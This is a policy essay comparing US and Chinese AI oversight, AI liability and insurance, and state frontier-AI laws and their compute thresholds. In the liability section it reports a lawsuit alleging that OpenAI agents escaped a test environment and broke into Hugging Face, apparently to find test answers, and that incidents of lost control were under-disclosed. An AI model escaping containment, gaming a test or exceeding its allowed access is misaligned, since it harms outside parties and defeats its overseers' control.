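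The exemption is also odd from a safety standpoint, because the review covers closed models, which a developer can switch off if a danger appears, but skips open ones, which a developer cannot recall. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, an ability that officials consider dangerous in a closed model today will appear in an unreviewed open model in about six months. That delay may be long enough to fix the most important software flaws, which is one purpose of giving trusted partners early access, but it does not permanently keep the ability from attackers.

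### What discretion selects for

A company can prepare for public rules alone, but when the rules are secret and officials decide case by case, it needs people who can find out what those officials want. OpenAI could send Altman to the White House and keep experts in Washington for weeks. A start-up with 50 employees would find either difficult, and it might not know whom to contact, since the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce all share the lead.

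When tests are classified, developers also need staff with security clearances. The order lets officials share results with developers "as appropriate", but normally only people with clearances can see classified details. Clearances take months, need a government sponsor and are rarely open to foreigners. A developer whose best safety researchers are not American may therefore learn that its model failed but not how. The order to Anthropic was harsher because it would have barred the company's foreign employees from using models they had helped to build.

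Uncertainty about how long a review will take also favours firms with more money. Suppose a start-up has enough cash for four months, so it can survive a review that always takes three. If the review instead takes either one month or five, with equal probability, the average wait is the same, but the start-up fails half the time. A large company with other products on sale can survive either wait. Published deadlines would therefore help small developers even if the average review got no shorter.

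A company can have these qualities without being careful. One with cleared staff and good contacts might also have strong security, or it might just have been large for longer. The review can select for safety only if careless companies find it harder to pass, and outsiders can't tell whether they do unless the results are published.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Government discretion can also select for developers willing to accept the government's terms, as a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier's products from its contracts.

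Anthropic challenged two parallel government designations in court, with different results. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

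The government has a serious argument. An army that relies on a supplier's software does not want the supplier to change or withdraw it during a war, and many people would rather have elected leaders than a company decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. But the Pentagon excluded only the developer that had asked for limits, although most developers that run their own models can change or withdraw them. If the courts accept that ability as a sufficient reason for exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude almost any of these developers.

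The designation may affect the industry more through other developers than through Anthropic. Anthropic had enough private customers to survive the loss of military work, and its share sale still went ahead in November. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would have to accept the government's terms or leave the market, so among military suppliers the designation selects against companies that insist on restrictions. Larger rivals can also learn from Anthropic's case not to insist on restrictions, even if no company leaves the market.

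### China's registration of AI services

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if its service can influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot. The company applies through the regulator's office in its province, and officials test the model themselves.

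A national standards committee published the technical requirements in February 2024, and a national standard took over from them in November 2025. They list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, but also terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. The 2024 document sets minimum tests:

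| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything that sounds political.

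Registration often takes months. Earlier rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to register a company with complete documents or explain a refusal, but the 2023 measures set no time limit for the security assessment. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice and passed on the second attempt. Companies still had to guess how to pass, even with published pass marks, because officials do not publish the questions they use themselves.

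The CAC counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. A company that builds an application on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure, and about 300 more applications had gone through it by November 2025. The number of developers is lower than these totals, because one company can register several services and many services adapt a model that someone else trained.

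### Why permission has not kept developers out

Start-ups were among the first to register. Baichuan, founded in April 2023, opened its chatbot to the public on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect.

One reason is that the measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company can train a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without registering, so it doesn't need permission before spending money on research, and it can earn some income or attract investors while it waits. A drug company, by contrast, must apply to the FDA before its first human trial.

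Open models lower the cost of entry further. A start-up can adapt a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek for a small fraction of the cost of training its own. If the original model is registered, the start-up can also use the simpler procedure, so the full assessment falls mostly to a few large model makers.

Local governments in China also want to attract AI companies. Several cities have offered vouchers for computing power, and some have paid companies a reward for completing registration. The provincial office that handles an application may therefore belong to a government that wants the application to succeed. American states similarly helped to found railroads in the nineteenth century. Public money may be supporting some AI companies that will not last, as it did with railroads in Massachusetts.

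Chinese developers face little competition at home from the best American models. China blocks many foreign services, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs there. This limited competition may have increased the number of Chinese developers as much as anything in the registration rules did. It also makes China's experience weak evidence of what a similar system would do in an open market.

Registration may have deterred some founders, even though a large number of services have registered. Nobody counts the founders who gave up, and the effect of the rules is hard to estimate because there is no comparable Chinese market without them. But the cost of training seems to be the greater obstacle for frontier developers. The start-up 01.AI, for example, stopped training the very largest models around the beginning of 2025 to focus on smaller models and applications.

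### What content tests select for

China's tests favour companies that can control what their models write. Large internet companies such as Baidu and ByteDance had employed moderators and built keyword filters for years before chatbots appeared. New firms can hire consultants or buy filters, so this advantage is probably moderate. Much of the tests' effect must also have come from companies adapting, because every company that wants to offer a public chatbot has to filter its training data and answers.

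Passing China's registration tests shows little about whether a developer's model poses a catastrophic risk. The pass mark for ordinary answers allows 100 unacceptable ones in a sample of 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for insults or errors, but even one correct answer about making a weapon could be too many. The tests also do not measure whether a model can break into computers or deceive the people who oversee it. China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary, and a company can register without following it.

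The skills needed to control content may overlap a little with those needed to handle more dangerous subjects. A company that has learned to filter its data, test its model on thousands of questions and monitor its users could apply the same methods there. But the assessment rewards it only for controlling content, so whether it does depends on its own priorities.

### Comparing the two systems

| | United States | China |
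|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nobody by law; in practice, developers of the strongest closed models | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Criteria | Classified threshold and unpublished framework | Published risks and pass marks, but secret official questions |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access, with no date for a decision | 30 working days for registration, none for the assessment |
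| Appeal | None under the order; lawsuits under other laws | No special procedure; general administrative law applies |
| Main costs | Delayed release, secure facilities, staff time | Preparing tests, filtering data and answers, months of waiting |

China's written procedure is more useful to newcomers, because they can read the pass marks and test their own models before applying. Chinese officials still have great discretion. Between July 2021 and April 2022, for example, they approved no new video games, although the licensing procedure remained in place. A company whose application stalls can in theory challenge the agency under general administrative law, but it needs that agency's goodwill for its next product. Courts protect American developers better, as the California ruling shows, but the appeals ruling and the limits on judicial review of export controls weaken that protection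 when the government cites national security.

The American tests concern a more dangerous ability than much of what China tests for, which is offensive or politically unwelcome speech. Cyberattacks can harm people who never chose to use the model. The United States also tests models before their public launch without adding a requirement for every small chatbot company.

The United States could keep those advantages and still publish more. China withholds its officials' questions but publishes the categories and pass marks. Similarly, the United States could keep its cyber tests classified while stating which developers the tests apply to, what those developers must submit and how soon they will get an answer. California's AI law and the EU AI Act already give developers written duties to plan for. Publishing the American requirements would let a new developer prepare without first being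 invited to the White House, though firms that officials know well would still have an advantage.

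## Liability, insurance and size thresholds for AI developers

American state laws on frontier AI put their heaviest duties on large developers. Lawsuits also deter rich companies more than those that couldn't pay damages. So these laws and lawsuits may do little to deter a small developer whose model could cause great harm.

### Who can sue over harm from AI

The United States has no general federal law on who pays when AI harms someone, so plaintiffs rely on older law. Injured people can sue developers and application makers for negligence or for selling a defective product. State attorneys general can sue over deceptive business practices or a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a whole community shares.

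Families brought some of the first cases. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the chatbot app as a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. By then Character Technologies had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, probably in part because of the lawsuits.

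Kentucky then sued the same company, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, the state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University. Suing Sam Altman personally could make other AI executives more cautious, since nineteenth-century New England bankers took fewer risks when their own wealth was at stake.

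California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the platform, apparently to find the answers to the test. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

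California seeks up to $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The maximum total would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $5 billion if each of a million misled Californians did. Courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

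California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its testing could affect OpenAI more than the fine. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT.

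The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one. People can claim for death, injury and damage to private property or data. If the developer is outside the EU, they can sue its importer or European representative. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most other claims to national law.

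### Which developers could pay

Large developers can already pay some very large claims. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and it continued to grow. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024.

The harm from AI could be far greater. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, and David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. The table shows how much of each loss three hypothetical developers could pay.

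| Harm | Start-up with $20 million | Developer with $2 billion | Listed company with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death, $10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mass claim, $1.5 billion | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Global cyberattack, $10 billion | 0.2% | 20% | 100% |
| Pandemic, $16 trillion | Almost nothing | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The start-up could not pay full damages for anything much larger than a single death, and none of the three could do so for a pandemic. A high stock market value helps less than it seems to, because the share price would collapse after a disaster, just when the company needed to sell new shares.

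Victims would find it harder to collect damages from developers of open models than from developers of closed ones, whether the developer is a university group or a company as rich as Meta. Victims would have to show which model an attacker had used, and the developer could blame the user who removed the model's safeguards. A victim who wins in an American court may be unable to collect from a Chinese company. People can also go on misusing copies of a model long after its developer has closed.

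### When insurers make firms safer

In Texas, compulsory bonds made small oil companies either take more care or leave the market. Compulsory insurance might have the same effect on AI developers. But insurance can also create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because the insurer pays for its accidents.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products, models when insurance makes companies more careful overall. In the model, the best level of care is the point at which another dollar of precaution would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. Several distortions keep companies below this level, including judgment-proofness, competition, overconfidence and the hope of a government rescue. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard, but the insurer can then raise it by charging careless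 customers more, inspecting them, requiring certain precautions, refusing cover or paying for safety research.

Insurance makes a firm safer overall only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for the moral hazard. This is more likely when the firm was far below the best level to begin with, as these invented scores show:

| Level of care | Routine product faults | Catastrophic accidents |
|---|---|---|
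| Best level | 100 | 100 |
| Without insurance | 95 | 50 |
| After moral hazard | 85 | 45 |
| After the insurer's efforts | 93 | 75 |
| Net effect of insurance | −2 | +25 |

An insurer can add little to a developer's incentive to prevent routine faults, because customers already punish developers for them. It can add much more to the incentive to prevent catastrophes, which mostly harm third parties and are easy to ignore until they happen.

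Trout finds several distortions in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, and they pay up front for safety research that rivals can then use. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, but that company would bear only part of the damage. Founders of young companies also tend to be optimistic.

Trout doubts that the market would correct these problems on its own and proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialized insurer would cover all of these developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers would own. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurance company that it sets up just for itself. Trout prefers this narrow mandate to a broad one for routine risks. Competing insurers have sometimes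 underpriced risks to win customers, which a single insurer would not need to do.

The members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents, so they have good reason to inspect one another. But a mutual with few members cannot spread its risk widely. If five developers each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, fair premiums would total $500 million a year. The chance of at least one accident in any year would be about 5 per cent, and if one happened after two years, the fund would hold only $1 billion to cover it. Members would therefore have to promise in advance to pay more after an accident, as American nuclear plant operators do.

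Unlike a start-up, a rich developer can make that promise credibly. The mutual's members would also be deciding whether to admit a future competitor. If a government made the insurance compulsory, it would need to control the terms of admission, or the mutual could become a private licensing body run by incumbents.

### What insurers cover and exclude

American insurers have been removing coverage for AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It would rule out claims over almost any use of AI.

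Specialists sell some of the missing cover. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to insure companies against claims over AI products that perform badly. Munich Re insures the performance guarantees AI makers give their customers. These policies are better suited to a company whose chatbot gives wrong answers than to one whose model might help someone start a pandemic.

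Frontier developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3 per cent of the losses from a cyberattack as costly as NotPetya.

The insurance exclusions may have more effect on which application makers survive. A hospital may refuse to buy from even a careful start-up if it has no insurance, while a large company can promise to pay claims from its own funds. Suppliers of implant materials made similar demands on device makers in the 1990s.

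### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify frontier developers that choose to apply. A certified developer would meet a higher standard of care, and in return people could not sue it in tort for injuries or losses caused by a customer's misuse of its model. The bodies would compete on cost and on how they check developers. Ball expects this system to adapt to new technology faster than a central regulator could.

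The protection would block a victim's injury claim against a certified developer over a killer's use of its chatbot, but not a state's consumer protection suit, because Ball leaves consumer protection law in place. It also would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test and no customer was involved.

Optional certification that protects developers from misuse claims would attract those that expect to lose the most from lawsuits. Suppose it costs $5 million a year. A rich developer that expects $50 million a year in claims would save $45 million by joining. A start-up with $10 million in assets and a 10 per cent yearly chance of a ruinous claim would avoid an expected loss of only $1 million, so it would stay out unless its customers insisted on a certificate. The higher standard would then apply to the companies that liability already deters,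 but not to the judgment-proof ones.

A rich developer of open models would value the protection highly, because anyone can misuse its models. But Ball acknowledges that open-model developers often cannot monitor how people use their models or stop them from removing safeguards, so these developers might struggle to qualify.

Critics can also object that developers would choose the most lenient certifier, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings on mortgage bonds before 2008. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. For instance, the government could cancel the protection of every developer that a careless certifier had approved, but it might hesitate if those developers were the industry's largest companies.

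Another objection is that victims could sue only the person who misused the model, who may be poor or impossible to find. Supporters can reply that a right to sue the developer is worth little after a catastrophe that no developer could pay for, and that checks might prevent the catastrophe. This reply is much weaker for smaller harms, which large developers can afford to compensate.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would require less of developers in return for protection from liability. A developer that had published a safety protocol would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, so a smaller company would remain fully liable for the same conduct. Its size threshold directly favours large firms, unlike those in most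 safety laws, which exempt small ones.

### What the frontier laws require

California enacted the first American frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, and later rewrote it to resemble California's. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely tracks the other two in its definitions and thresholds. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

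| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Closely follows the other two states | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents | The same, and file a disclosure statement and pay fees | Similar, with independent audits from 2028 | Test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
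| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |
| Relief for smaller developers | Lighter duties and no fines | The same, and an exemption for university research | Audits only for large developers | Simpler ways to comply; fewer documents for open models below the systemic-risk level |

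The states define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. In AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Most of the incidents that a developer must report involve death, injury or harm on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California's frontier law probably did not require OpenAI to report it, which may be why the state relied on older law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) explains that the EU also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk.

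The penalties differ even more. The European maximum for a company with revenue of $20 billion is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. For a start-up with revenue of €20 million, it is €15 million, three-quarters of the start-up's revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

New York's law comes closest to licensing. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prohibits a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement covers ownership and contact details, so the requirement registers developers without assessing whether their models are safe.

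Developers must also follow their own published frameworks, which makes their voluntary promises legally binding. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating this rule in California's law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied the claim (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026)). But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law could also reward vague frameworks, because a company that promises little has fewer commitments to violate.

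### Who the thresholds cover

California and New York add up the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes the developer makes. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the laws apply.

The developer must itself have used that much computing power or intend to use it. A start-up that makes small changes to someone else's open model does not become a frontier developer just because the original was large. EU guidelines similarly treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one, generally only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

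The revenue test leaves out some well-funded companies with little revenue. A company with nothing on sale, like Safe Superintelligence in its first year, would be exempt from the main state duties no matter how large a model it trained. But the test counts affiliates' revenue, so a start-up can become a large developer as soon as a bigger company buys control of it.

New York's original law would have covered more of these companies. It applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators replaced that test with the revenue threshold.

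### Why computing power is a weakening test

Legislators chose computing power because it was easy to measure and had predicted which models would be the most capable, but it is becoming a weaker predictor. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted the same stages of training as the state laws do, Anthropic had no duty under California's law to publish safety reports for them, although one larger model would make the company a frontier developer. The EU's duties would apply to any of these models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

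Better methods explain part of the change. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that became more capable by using more computing power on each question after training. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and a law that measures each one separately would not account for their combined capabilities.

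Deciding which computation to count toward a threshold has also become harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computation that one model uses to write training data for another. The EU counts the computation used to make such data, while the California and New York definitions do not mention it. Two laws with similar thresholds may therefore cover different models.

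A fixed compute threshold can miss some of the most capable models today, and falling costs will bring many less advanced models above it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that training with 10^26 operations would cost $31 million by 2029, down from $155 million in 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

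If regulation instead depended on tests for dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not testing. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a rule will cover them and whether outsiders can check.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, rather than use the model as the main test for regulation. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Unlike drug companies, AI developers constantly change their products and must keep defending them against new attacks.

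Rules that apply to a whole company could cover dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a developer might combine a very capable agent with a weaker model that knows about biological weapons. These rules could also cover models that the company uses only internally.

Their sample rule would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or planned to in the current one. It would cover rich start-ups with no revenue, which the state laws mostly do not. A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. The few firms that spend this much are also easy to watch.

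The main objection is that a small developer can also do great harm. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies may in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept the objection and admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest strengthening critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

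The objection is more serious the faster others catch up and the longer defences take to build. As with the American exemption for open models, the delay before others catch up may be long enough to repair important software but too short to make and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus. Company size is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which developers must study new dangers, but a poor one for deciding who must guard against known ones.

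### What compliance costs

Developers have published little about what these laws cost them. The costs are probably modest for the leading developers, because the laws largely require what those companies were already doing. California lets a developer use the system card it normally publishes with a model as its transparency report. CSIS found that state bills resembling industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. New York also cut its penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

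OpenAI has asked Congress to adopt much of the state approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to write the three states' laws into federal law and then override the states. This suggests OpenAI can accept the duties, but it may also want to prevent the other 47 states from adding their own. The existing laws differ in ways that take up staff time. A developer has 15 days to report most serious incidents in California and 72 hours in New York.

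The Illinois audits will add an expense, and New York will divide the cost of running its programme among large developers. If staff, audits and fees came to $10 million a year, they would equal about 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. This gives companies near the threshold a reason to stay below it, as some banks did at $10 billion in assets. But a frontier developer that held down its revenue would struggle to pay for its next model, whereas a bank can stay the same size for years.
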